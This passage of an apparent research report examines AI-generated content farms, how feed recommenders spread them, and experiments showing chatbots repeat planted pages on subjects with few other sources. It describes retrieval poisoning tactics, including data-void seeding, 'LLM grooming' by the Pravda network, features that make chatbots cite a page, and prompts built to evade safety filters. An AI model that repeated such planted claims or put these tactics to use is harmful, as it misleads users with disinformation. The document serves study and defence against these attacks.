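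Theory suggests that the advantage of volume is hard to remove. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (2021) analyses algorithms that learn by trying out options. The simplest kind shows randomly chosen items some of the time. A producer that owns 10 of 100 items gets 10% of those random showings. If it adds 90 near-copies, it owns 100 of 190 and gets 53%. A more sophisticated standard algorithm, UCB1, also rewards copying. The paper aims to remove this incentive with algorithms that take account of who owns each item. But a farm operator could spread the copies over many accounts, which the platform would then have to link.

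Some operators already publish several versions of the same story to improve the odds that a feed will recommend one of them. According to Jordaan, the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach found this practice under one byline that carried 500 articles a day.

Farms can also make the trials less useful for everybody. *After One-Click Video* (2026) simulates a year on a free video platform and varies only how much AI multiplies production. Once output rises more than three to five times, the trials no longer pick out the good videos, and the platform loses users and advertising revenue. This happens because users have limited attention for testing new videos, and AI does not increase it. The exact threshold depends on the simulation's assumptions.

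### Google Discover in France and Britain

Google Discover is a feed of articles on Android phones and in Google's apps, chosen based on a person's past searches and other activity. Manach's list of AI-generated news sites, most of them French, grew from about 4,000 in July 2025 to nearly 15,000 a year later. The sites' operators earn money either from ads shown to Discover readers or from selling links, according to Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*. In the summer of 2025, almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most were AI-generated, Manach told Jordaan.

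The audience figures come from Médiamétrie, a French audience-measurement company that automatically records the browsing of 20,000 people on computers, phones and tablets. Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, combined its data with a list of 251 AI-generated sites that had appeared among Discover's top 1,000. In October 2025, these sites reached 15.7 million people, or 24.5% of the French population. The visits were brief:

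| Average day, October 2025 | News sites | AI-generated sites |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 17.3 million | 1.7 million |
| Pages per visitor | 10 | 3 |
| Time per visitor | 11 min 14 s | 1 min 15 s |
| Time per page | 68 s | 25 s |

AI sites had about a tenth as many daily visitors as news sites but only about 1% of the reading time. The short visits may not matter to an operator, because an ad can earn money even if the reader leaves after 25 seconds.

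On an average day in France, 84% of people who visited an AI-generated site also visited a news site, compared with 36% of all internet users. Visitors to AI sites used the internet more in general, which explains part of the difference, and they were older. Among people aged 50 to 64, 37.5% visited at least one of the AI sites during the month. These national figures can't show whether readers in towns with little news coverage saw more AI content, but they do show that AI sites can reach a very large audience that already has plenty of reliable news.

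In 77% of cases, the last site people visited before an AI-generated one belonged to Google. This figure combines Discover with search and other Google services, so it doesn't show how many readers came from Discover. The researchers had also chosen the sites because Discover recommended them, so the share is probably lower for farms in general. Discover doesn't recommend most farms. Krug and Manach's 251 sites were only 2.8% of the 8,900 that Manach had listed by then, although many of the others may exist mainly to sell links.

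Success was also concentrated among a few operators. Of the sites panel members visited, 87% had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month, but one operator's sites together reached 7.3 million people. This is roughly what one would expect if each site cost little to launch and had a small chance of drawing a large audience.

A second edition of the study, GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), found faster growth. The AI-generated sites reached 23 million people in April 2026, nearly 40% of the population. GESTE is an association of French online publishers, which compete with these sites. Just over 60% of the traffic came from Google and 17% from Meta, the owner of Facebook. The new list contained 232 sites and also drew on recommendations by Microsoft's MSN portal, so the two editions are not fully comparable.

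*Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform* (Waugh, 2025) describes similar false stories shown to British readers, from sites that had appeared almost overnight. Discover showed one story, about new driving licence rules for people over 62, an estimated 41 million times, and two others, about a higher state pension age, more than 10 million times each. These estimates come from commercial tools that track Discover, and they count showings rather than readers. If 5% of the 41 million showings led to a visit, the story would have earned about $20,500 at the county example's rate of $10 per thousand views.

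Malcolm Coles, the consultant who spotted these stories, thinks spammers chose pensions because people reliably click on stories about them. Many British publishers already write about pension changes for the same reason, so the spammers were adding new false details to a crowded subject that was already in demand.

Press Gazette's *Google promises Discover fix as more fake AI stories top rankings* reports that Coles also believes spammers buy lapsed web addresses and use them to get stories into Discover. If so, some of the apparently new sites could draw on the reputation their addresses already had.

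Operators can profit even when readers dislike what they find. Manach told Jordaan that two operators earned more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site on Discover. Readers spent a long time on one deceptive article because they were examining it and writing complaints, and the recommender counted the extra time as a sign of interest.

A farm can also try to reach its first readers again without relying on the feed. PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes a fraud operation that used AI-generated articles in Discover to persuade people to turn on browser notifications, through which the operators could send them scam messages directly.

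### AI images on Facebook

Facebook used to show people mainly posts from friends and pages they followed. Posts from other sources rose from 8% of feed views in spring 2021 to 24% in summer 2023, according to Meta's figures in DiResta and Goldstein (2024), *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*. This change let new pages reach people who had never heard of them.

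DiResta and Goldstein studied 125 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images without labelling them. Half the pages had more than 81,000 followers. One image of a kitchen, posted by a former cooking page, received 40 million views and was among Facebook's most viewed posts of the quarter. Many pages linked to an outside website in the first comment, and some of those websites were content farms that appeared to consist mostly of AI text.

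The most common subjects were houses and cabins (43 pages), children (28), wood carvings (19) and Jesus (13). One image of Jesus as a crab drew 209,000 reactions. It's hard to call any of these subjects an underserved niche. Pages also changed subject over time, posting a few dozen snow carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then plates of sushi. This pattern is consistent with owners testing which subjects made money, although the researchers didn't interview any owners.

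Some evidence suggests that Facebook's recommender spread the images. DiResta and Goldstein saw more of them in their feeds after they began clicking on them, and two colleagues had seen some before doing any research. But Facebook doesn't publish how many views of each post come from people who don't follow the page. Their sample of pages also isn't representative, because the researchers found pages by searching for repeated captions and looking for obvious errors in the images.

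An established page may have an advantage over a new one. In *SocRipple*, Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni (2025) describe a Meta system that first shows a new video to its creator's own connections, then to people who resemble the early viewers who responded. In tests it increased the distribution of new videos by 36%. A system like this would help anyone who took over an account with existing followers. Fifty of the 125 pages had changed their names, often from names related to a different subject. A page for a touring band, Rock the Nation USA, had about 9,400 followers when someone hijacked it in December 2023 and renamed it Life Nature. It gained more than 300,000 followers within about a week, though some may have been fake accounts.

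### Fast-growing YouTube channels

In August 2025, a *Guardian* analysis found that nearly one in ten of the world's fastest-growing YouTube channels posted only AI-generated material, according to The Decoder. This doesn't prove that the recommender favours AI videos. If one in five new channels were AI-only, for example, AI-only channels would be less likely than others to grow that fast. Kapwing's test with a new YouTube account has the same problem, because only Google knows how much AI video people upload.

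Both findings fit the idea that volume brings an audience even on well-covered subjects. So does the network DFRLab investigated, in which more than two dozen channels drew nearly two billion views with videos about the war in Ukraine.

### What platforms have done

Google's rules concern how and why someone publishes. In January 2024, Google said it did not focus on whether a person or AI had produced an article, as 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* reported. In October 2025, it told Waugh that it fights "mass-produced, low-quality content" and has policies against pages made mainly to manipulate Search and Discover. These rules spare honest publishers who use AI, but Google must judge an operator's purpose, and a farm can make money before that happens.

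Two weeks later, Google promised a fix for the spam in Discover, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Working On Fixing Google Discover AI Spam Problem* (2025). The French figures show little sign that the fix worked in France. Google's share of traffic to the AI-generated sites fell between October 2025 and April 2026, but their monthly audience grew by 46%, so Google probably sent them more readers than before. This is uncertain because the list of sites changed, and the growth might have been faster without the fix.

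In January 2026 YouTube closed 16 of the largest AI slop channels, which together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). Those views were about 7% of the 63 billion that Kapwing had counted for AI slop channels three months earlier. Removing a channel ends its income, but its owner can upload similar videos under a new name and get a new set of trial showings.

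YouTube's July 2026 payment rules apply to a wider group. According to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026), a channel can't earn advertising money if it uploads many videos that are low-quality and repetitive, manipulate viewers' emotions, or use AI characters to discuss sensitive subjects. In the profit condition described earlier, this reduces revenue per view to zero, so even a very cheap video loses money. But the rules affect only YouTube's own payments, so a channel that sells products, sends viewers to another site or works for a political sponsor can still profit from the free showings.

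Many creators who make videos without AI have never appeared on camera, and they say YouTube's measures against AI slop are hurting them too. Constantin reports that YouTube's recommender now favours videos with a visible host, and that YouTube is testing a survey in which viewers rate on a five-point scale how much a video seems like AI slop. Viewers could easily mistake a human narrator over stock footage for a machine. A large farm can hire a host, as the political channels that offered $26 a video did. A preference for visible hosts may therefore hurt an honest one-person channel more than it hurts a well-funded farm.

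*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes uneven responses from other platforms. Pinterest has introduced filters for AI images, and TikTok has expanded its automatic labels. One requirement of TikTok's payment programme is at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days. If every trial showing counted as a view, a farm could still reach that total without a popular video, by posting 200 videos that each got 500 showings.

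Facebook demoted the clickbait websites that DiResta and Goldstein reported to it, but Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president, has since said that the platform treats AI slop the same as human-made posts. Users who like or share a post then see more like it, and some who respond to AI images don't realize the images are AI-generated. In DiResta and Goldstein's study, users congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting.

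## Do chatbots repeat a farm's page when few others exist?

Chatbots often repeat a page when it is the only one on its subject. Guerra and colleagues invented 56 claims, published one page about each, and found that the page turned up in 31% of chatbot answers. Nobody has run the same experiment on well-covered subjects, so it is unclear how much of that rate comes from scarcity. Fake local news sites in the 2026 midterm campaign suggest that how a chatbot selects its sources also strongly affects what it repeats.

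### From a question to an answer

Suppose a parent asks a web-searching chatbot whether a children's supplement called Ulvexa is safe. Guerra and colleagues invented the supplement as an example.

1. The software determines whether to search the web or answer from what the language model learned in training. An unfamiliar name makes a search more likely.
2. The model writes one or more search queries.
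3. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the software selects some for the model to read. It may repeat this step with new queries.
4. The model writes an answer based on those pages, usually with links to a few of them.

If the seller of Ulvexa wrote every page that mentions it, a chatbot's answer will be based only on those pages. Unlike a page of search results, the answer won't show that only two or three pages mention Ulvexa.

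The number of links in a chatbot's answer is a poor guide to how many pages exist on a topic, because chatbots cite few pages even when they find many. In an analysis of deliberately difficult questions, ChatGPT cited only 229 of the 9,587 pages it retrieved.

A chatbot can still tell the reader where a claim comes from. In an example from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), ChatGPT was asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. It answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

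### Fifty-six invented claims

Guerra and colleagues divided their 56 claims roughly equally among the five types of data void. One claim, tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow, was that small aircraft are always red. Another involved a new name for pork-barrel spending, "Pig-Bucket Expenditure", and a third was that governments were using 5G towers to push people into rural areas. The researchers chose harmless claims and checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them online. They then had ChatGPT write a page of 700 to 1,000 words about each.

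Twenty-five days after publishing the pages, they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in three tones, which produced 504 responses:

| What happened to the page | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answer repeated its content and linked to it | 144 | 28.6% |
| The answer repeated its content without a link | 5 | 1.0% |
| The answer linked to it without repeating its content | 7 | 1.4% |
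| The page did not appear | 348 | 69.0% |

The site that hosted the page made the largest difference:

| Visibility of the host site | Claims | Responses in which the page appeared |
|---|---|---|
| High (over six years old, with links from other sites) | 20 | 56.1% |
| Medium (new, but in Google's index) | 21 | 29.1% |
| Low (new, and left for search engines to discover) | 15 | 0% |

Excluding the low-visibility pages, the overall rate was 42.3%. A data void therefore does not help a farm that search engines have not found yet. A farm that uses a defunct newspaper's web address may start with visibility similar to the high level in this experiment.

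Claims tied to recent events had the highest odds of appearing in answers, about 3.6 times the average. One page said that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding, and all nine answers about it cited the page. Conspiracy questions had the lowest odds, 0.29 times the average, perhaps because loaded wording makes chatbots answer more cautiously. Results also varied widely among claims of the same type, and Guerra and colleagues could not explain why.

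The experiment's main limitation as a test of the niche explanation is that every claim was in a data void. It shows that one page can be enough when it has no competition, but not how much less often that page would appear if ten reliable pages covered the same subject. The closest comparison is a claim about an acrylic-nail company that the researchers attached to the heavily covered Jeffrey Epstein files. The page with that claim appeared in one of nine responses, but a single claim is very little evidence.

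The questions also contained the invented terms or claims, as if the user had already heard them. Someone who asked which supplements are safe for children, without naming Ulvexa, would be much less likely to get the seller's page. The 31% rate is therefore a poor measure of how often ordinary users see content from farms. Guerra and colleagues consider their result a lower bound on what a determined propagandist could achieve, since a real campaign could publish many pages that appear to confirm each other.

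### Does a sceptical question help?

The researchers asked neutral, enthusiastic and doubtful versions of each question. Overall, 26.8% of the answers that repeated a page's content included a warning nearby, such as "unverified".

| Tone of the question | Page appeared | Answers repeating it that included a warning | All answers that repeated it without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.0% | 16.0% | 25.0% |
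| Excited | 33.9% | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| Sceptical | 28.0% | 40.9% | 15.5% |

Tone had no statistically significant effect on whether the page appeared, but sceptical questions drew more warnings. The figure in the last column probably matters most to users, and sceptical questions reduced it from 25% to 15.5%. That is a useful improvement, but most answers that repeated a page's content still expressed no doubt about it. Using more of a page's words in a neutral question raised the share of answers that included the page from 31.0% to 38.7%.

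Even a warning may not help if it comes too late. In NPR's test, Meta's chatbot attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it. The chatbot didn't caution that the story was unconfirmed until the sixth paragraph.

The sample was large enough to show that no tone or chatbot halved or doubled the average odds of a page appearing. Halving the odds would lower a 31% rate to about 18%. A smaller effect, such as a fall to 25%, remains possible.

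The chatbots' overall rates were similar, at 33.3% for Gemini and 29.8% for each of the others, but they drew on different sites. Gemini's answers included the page 78% of the time when it was on the established site and only 14% of the time when it was on a new, indexed one. ChatGPT's rates were 38% and 43%. The three chatbots answered the same questions, so the claims can't explain this contrast. The contrast may not hold for current versions, because the study used ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash and both companies have since released newer models.

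### Flooding or scarcity?

A chatbot could repeat a farm's claims because nobody else has covered the subject, or because the farm has published so much. Researchers have argued about this mostly in connection with the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 sites that republish Russian propaganda. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, says the network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week to influence AI models rather than human readers. People in the field call this tactic "LLM grooming".

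NewsGuard, where Sadeghi works, tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims in March 2025. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. NewsGuard had found a similar rate, 31.75%, in a 2024 test of claims from Storm-1516, the Russian operation that imitates local newspapers. Some sites in that test had names such as the "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

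| Type of question | Questions | Responses | References to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's test | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Broad claims that reputable media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Details that appeared only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful flooding should make chatbots refer to Pravda across all types of question. Instead, the references came in response to narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, where the chatbots had few better sources. The researchers concluded that data voids were the more likely cause.

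The evidence for this is weaker than the total of 416 responses suggests. Almost all the references came from Copilot, whose copies nearly always gave matching answers. With eight copies answering each question, as few as five questions could account for all 34 references. If so, all five would fall among the ten narrow questions by chance about 20% of the time. The narrow questions also closely matched the wording of Pravda stories, so Pravda pages may have appeared because they fitted the query well, regardless of what else was available.

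Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard's test, saying that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The choice of questions can explain at most part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had come from the five questions adapted from NewsGuard, the rate for those questions would have been only 13%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the chatbots tested, the exact wording and how each team judged the answers.

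Sadeghi wrote four months before Alyukov and colleagues published, and already gave data voids a large role. She says chatbots do well on events that many outlets have covered, such as the massacre in Bucha, and badly on obscure claims, such as the invented death of a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen. But she also argues that volume matters. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda and were repeating false Russian claims from other propaganda sites. NewsGuard sells AI companies debunkings and lists of such sites, so it has an interest in this view.

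The two explanations are compatible, as the online journal Ridl points out. A network that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week will cover some subjects that nobody else does, so flooding is one way to find data voids. Guerra and colleagues' experiment shows that flooding isn't necessary, since one page was often enough, but more pages could still have an effect. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of reliable pages constant and varying the number of false ones.

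Chatbots did better in a more recent test. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six of them 30 questions based on false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Users who get a chatbot's answer instead of a results page are therefore not always worse off. But NewsGuard had written a fact check of every claim in the test, so reliable pages may have been available for most of them, and chatbots may do worse on topics with few reliable pages. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which NPR cites, found more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

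Chatbots can also fill some voids by reading other languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found and summarised debunkings that existed only in Turkish. But Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. A reliable page in another language helps only if the chatbot's searches return it.

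### Does ChatGPT favour near-empty pages?

A farm with thousands of nearly blank pages would benefit if chatbots kept returning to pages with little on them. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, tested this using the server logs of their own company, Glasp. Its site has individual pages for many YouTube videos, some with an article based on the video's transcript and some without. The logs recorded each time ChatGPT fetched a page for a user between 27 October and 23 November 2026.

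Watanabe and Nakayashiki expected ChatGPT to return to empty pages more often than to pages with articles. In their planned analysis, it returned to empty pages 0.84 times as often, after they adjusted for earlier fetches and the age of the video. The gap almost disappeared (0.96) when they counted all fetches instead of only repeat ones. Among pages that ChatGPT had fetched at least four times in the previous two weeks, the ratio was 1.14, not statistically different from 1. These results are therefore not good evidence that ChatGPT favours either kind of page.

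Human visits differed more. Pages with articles received about 2.4 times as many visits from people who followed a chatbot's link, and the ratio ranged from 1.7 to 2.7 on other measures. If a chatbot repeats a farm's content and the user doesn't click, an ad-funded farm earns little or nothing, but a political sponsor may still get the exposure it paid for.

The logs also showed that 57.8% of the pages ChatGPT fetched had received no visit in the previous 28 days from Google's or Bing's crawler, the software that collects pages for a search engine. Those pages could still have been in the search engines' indexes from earlier visits, so the finding is consistent with the complete failure of Guerra and colleagues' low-visibility pages.

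These results come from one site, and Glasp mostly wrote articles for pages that were already in demand, which could explain some of the extra visits. The researchers fixed their plan in advance, but in a record that outsiders can't check. They may also have lost some data from the first three days. They compared only pages that ChatGPT had fetched at least once, so they can't say whether ChatGPT is less likely to fetch an empty page. They also didn't measure how many other sites covered each video, so an empty page may not be in an underserved niche, for example if the video is famous.

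### Fake local news in House races

Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, Huo asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. According to Huo, the Beacon presented itself as a local news outlet but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

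The Beacon was one of 37 related sites that the security firm VisionHeight had identified. Most promoted Democrats, and ten each promoted a single candidate in a competitive House race. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that someone registered all but one of the sites within eight minutes on 15 September. The batches of articles led VisionHeight to suspect that the operator had used AI. Nobody has identified the operator, and McCann did not respond to NPR's questions.

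On 22 and 23 October, NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, or about half. Gemini never cited it, though it declined to answer seven questions. The sites did not appear on the first page of Google's results or in its AI summaries.

All three products could draw on the same web, so a shortage of reliable pages can't explain the difference between them. The Beacon was only five weeks old, so the result resembles Guerra and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT repeated pages on new sites about three times as often as Gemini did. Google says it builds its AI features on its search ranking, which is meant to block spam.

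Google's products may have had help avoiding the sites, however. In early October, at least one of the sites appeared on Google's first page of results, above the election reference site Ballotpedia. Google said it found that this case broke its policies and acted quickly. If it removed the whole network before NPR's test, the difference could be due more to a timely complaint than to better selection. NPR also asked each question only once, although chatbots can answer the same question differently. After OpenAI said it improves ChatGPT's answers when people report problems, NPR repeated one question five times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

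A shortage of other pages may still have helped the network. Competitive House races get a lot of coverage, but few outlets are likely to have compared the candidates in one district on affordability. ChatGPT cited a site from the network every time for five Michigan city council candidates, whose races probably got much less coverage. NPR did not count the reliable pages available for each question, so its results don't show whether ChatGPT relied on the network more when there were fewer of them.

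Gemini appears less likely to use new sites, but that would offer less protection against a content farm at an old web address, such as the revived *Ashland Daily Tidings*.

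## Does publishing reliable content crowd the fakes out?

Publishing reliable content can push an AI content farm down the search results, but nobody appears to have shown that it makes farms lose money or close. The nearest evidence comes from simulations and from Canada, where Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in 2023. This evidence suggests that reliable and unreliable publishers compete for the same readers less directly than the idea of crowding out implies.

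### Rank, readers and profit

Crowding out can mean that a farm falls in the rankings, that fewer people read it, or that it stops making money. In this invented example, a farm earns $600 a year from searches for news about one county, and all its pages rank first. The top four results draw 30%, 15%, 10% and 7% of clicks. Reliable publishers then add pages that rank above the farm's:

| Reliable pages above the farm | Farm's share of clicks | Farm's revenue | Profit if it costs $385 to run | Profit if it costs $100 to run |
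|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $600 | $215 | $500 |
| 1 | 15% | $300 | −$85 | $200 |
| 2 | 10% | $200 | −$185 | $100 |
| 3 | 7% | $140 | −$245 | $40 |

One reliable page per search would drive out a farm with costs of $385, but a farm with costs of $100 would stay even after three, despite losing 77% of its readers. As language models get cheaper, more farms will have costs close to $100, and reliable publishers will find it harder to drive them out.

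The table assumes that reliable publishers answer every query, but the farm covers 7,300 queries a year and a small newspaper might cover 100 of them. If every query brings in the same revenue, three reliable pages on each of those 100 would reduce the farm's income from $600 to about $594. To make the $385 farm unprofitable, reliable publishers would have to cover about 3,400 queries, or more if the farm cut its costs by dropping the queries it was losing.

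But demand is rarely so even. If the newspaper's 100 queries brought in half of the farm's revenue, the farm's income would fall to $370, just below its costs. A small newsroom that wants to hurt a farm should therefore start with the subjects most people search for, such as school closures or election results, even if others have less coverage.

All of this applies only to readers who search. A feed has no fixed top position for a reliable page to take. A farm with a political sponsor could also keep its income even if it lost all its readers.

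### A data void as a game

Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Void Exploits*, simulated a contest between a "disinformer" and a "mitigator" who both try to fill a data void. They used Wikipedia as a small substitute for the web:

1. They picked two articles on rival ideas, such as rationalism and empiricism, and arbitrarily gave one to each side.
2. They removed the pages that linked to only one of the two articles. A search for words typical of those pages then found almost nothing relevant.
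3. In each turn, both sides put back one of their own pages.
4. The simulation ranked pages by how well they matched the search and by how many important pages linked to them.
5. Each side scored the sum of 1/rank for its pages. A side with pages in first and fourth place would score 1 + ¼ = 1.25.

The mitigator could add pages at random, add the best-linked pages first, or balance rank against cost, since well-linked pages cost more. Adding the best-linked pages first beat the other strategies 95% of the time in the first half of the game. In practice, this would mean persuading a well-known site to publish a correction early, before turning to dozens of obscure ones.

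The strategy made no difference to the final result, because both sides eventually put back all their pages. The disinformer finished ahead in three of the four contests:

| Disinformer and mitigator | Pages | Final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative and procedural languages | 32 and 39 | 3.04 and 1.36 |
| Optimism and pessimism | 119 and 133 | 3.42 and 2.69 |
| Rationalism and empiricism | 58 and 117 | 3.04 and 2.70 |
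| Classical and Keynesian economics | 240 and 90 | 1.41 and 4.97 |

The side with fewer pages won all four contests. That is too few to establish a rule, but it shows that a side can't win on volume alone. This is encouraging for reliable publishers, since a typical farm has many pages and few links from important sites, though less so where a farm has taken over an old newspaper's web address and the links that come with it.

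The simulation may overstate how well the mitigator would do, because both sides add pages at the same speed. A real farm can publish 20 articles in the time a reporter takes to write one. The simulation also measures only rank, so it can't show whether the loser would run out of readers or money.

Mannino and colleagues also reconstructed a real case from old Google results. Nellie Ohr was a little-known American whose husband worked at the Department of Justice. In 2017 her name began to circulate in a conspiracy theory about the investigation into Donald Trump's campaign and Russia. Pages attacking the investigation filled the void first. Pages debunking the theory followed, and the two competed for about two years before the rankings settled. The debunking pages ranked highest when large outlets such as *The New York Times* covered the story. Interest in her name also peaked then, so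 many people who searched for it may have found reliable pages.

When the researchers replayed the case with the best-linked debunking pages published first, the mitigator led for longer at the start. The pages' actual publication order did about as well as a random order, probably because their publishers did not coordinate.

### Do voids fill by themselves?

Google has tried warning people about poor results, which requires no new content. It showed one banner when it lacked confidence in the overall quality of the results, and another when nothing matched the search well. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, and repeated the searches three times between October 2023 and September 2024.

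About 1% of the queries produced a banner, almost always the one for poor matches. The low-quality banner appeared for 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. Robertson and colleagues trained a model to recognise results like those that had received this banner. It flagged 58 times as many pages of results as Google had in the first round, and 29 times as many in the second. Google seems to have dropped the low-quality banner around August 2024, although the results were not much better.

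The same data suggest that voids don't fill without special effort. Only about a third of the links Google returned for a query were still there five months later, so new pages were replacing old ones. Yet the average quality score of the sites rose only from 0.782 to 0.792, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the whole period. Queries that had received the low-quality banner in both of the first two rounds scored 0.627 in the second and 0.619 in the third. If reliable publishers had been gradually filling these voids, the scores should have risen.

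However, publishing reliable content could not have helped with some of the queries. People had shared them to send others to particular pages, and 1.5% contained an advanced search command, which can restrict the results to a single site. If a search returns only pages from Natural News, a health agency's page can't appear in the results.

Nobody appears to have published a study of what happened to content farms after a health body or fact-checker deliberately filled information voids. *Datavoidant* (2022) describes an AI tool to help journalists address political data voids on social media before anyone exploits them, but finding voids doesn't show that filling them works. In the chatbot test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots debunked most of the false claims, all of which had been fact-checked. This suggests that published fact checks may help, but the test included no claims without fact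 checks for comparison.

A randomized trial would be fairly cheap. A health agency could list 200 questions where content farms rank highly in search results, publish answers to 100 of them chosen at random, and after six months compare the farms' rankings and visits between the two groups.

Such a trial should include chatbots, where a page in fourth place may get no readers. Guerra and colleagues identified five features that made chatbots more likely to find and cite a page: correct technical terms, a summary near the top, citations in the text, statistics and safety advice. A health agency can easily include all five, and a farm can copy them. But the farm can't copy the agency's reputation, and the agency's site is usually well established, which mattered more in the experiment than anything else the researchers varied.

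### Canada without news on Facebook

Canada provides a natural experiment in removing reliable content. The Online News Act of 2023 required large platforms to negotiate payments to Canadian news outlets. Meta refused to pay, and in August 2023 it blocked news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users. If reliable news crowds out unreliable material, the block should have helped unreliable publishers.

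Parker, Park and colleagues (2024), in *When journalism is turned off*, compared Facebook activity before the ban and during the rest of 2023. National news outlets lost about 64% of their engagement (reactions, comments and shares), and local outlets lost about 85%. Almost half of the local outlets soon stopped posting. But the researchers saw no gain for 183 pages that belonged to politicians, campaign groups and commentators.

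After the ban, links to known misinformation sites fell from 2.8% to 1.4% of all links in political Facebook groups. The number of such links per day fell by about 55%, although the total hardly changed because the period after the ban was about twice as long as the period before it. Parker and colleagues suggest that users thought of these sites as news and assumed they could no longer share them. Meta may also have blocked some of the sites as news outlets.

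The ban did not remove all news from Facebook, which weakens the test. Members of the groups began posting screenshots of articles, and these drew as much total engagement as news links had before. Readers could still see some of the reporting, but the outlets that had paid for it lost the visits.

The Star's *When Facebook blocks news, studies show the political risks that follow* (2024) describes a NewsGuard analysis that seems to contradict these findings. Unreliable sources' share of engagement rose from 2.2% in the 90 days before the ban to 6.9% in the 90 days after it. But even if engagement with unreliable sources stayed the same, a fall of about 70% in engagement with reliable ones would raise the unreliable share from 2.2% to about 7%. That fall is between the losses Parker and colleagues measured for national and local outlets.

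The two results are therefore compatible. Unreliable sources probably became a larger part of what Canadians saw on Facebook mainly because there was less other content. By the same reasoning, adding reliable content could reduce the farms' share of a feed without reducing the number of people who read them.

*Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that a year after the ban, Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and had not made it up on other platforms. *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that engagement across all platforms fell by 89% for rural outlets in the six months after the ban, compared with 48% for outlets in large cities. Outlets in mid-sized cities also lost 89%, so remoteness can't fully explain the difference. Several large owners of local papers were also in financial trouble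 at the time, so the ban wasn't the only cause of the losses.

Lavigne and colleagues also surveyed 1,518 Canadians about the political posts in their social media feeds. A third of social media users often saw posts from traditional media, and AI-generated posts were almost as common. Of those who saw AI posts, 74% wanted fewer of them. These figures don't establish that AI content replaced the missing news, because the survey has no comparable figures from before the ban and AI content has also spread in countries without a ban.

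News outlets can still win attention where they publish. In a comparison with political influencers during 135 major events between 2023 and 2025, outlets received 88% of the engagement on TikTok and 68% on YouTube, but influencers received 89% on X. Fewer than 5% of rural outlets were active on either TikTok or YouTube by 2025, so reliable rural reporting is mostly missing from the video feeds that synthetic channels use to reach viewers.

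A return of news to Facebook and Instagram in Canada could provide a better experiment. Meta's head of public policy in Canada said in November 2026 that this was "very likely", Shankar (2026) reported in *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada*. The culture minister would not discuss the talks, according to Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says* (2026). If news does return, a large amount of reliable content will reappear at once. Researchers could then see whether content farms lose readers, as long as they start recording views of farm pages beforehand and track both the number of views and the farms' share.

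### Readers who learn about AI fakes

Fakes might help reliable publishers by making readers value them more. Campante, Durante and colleagues tested this with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026). In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, 94% of them subscribers, were randomly assigned one of two quizzes. One quiz asked which pictures AI had generated, and the other asked in which countries photographs had been taken. Readers answered 28% of the AI questions correctly, compared with 88% of the country questions.

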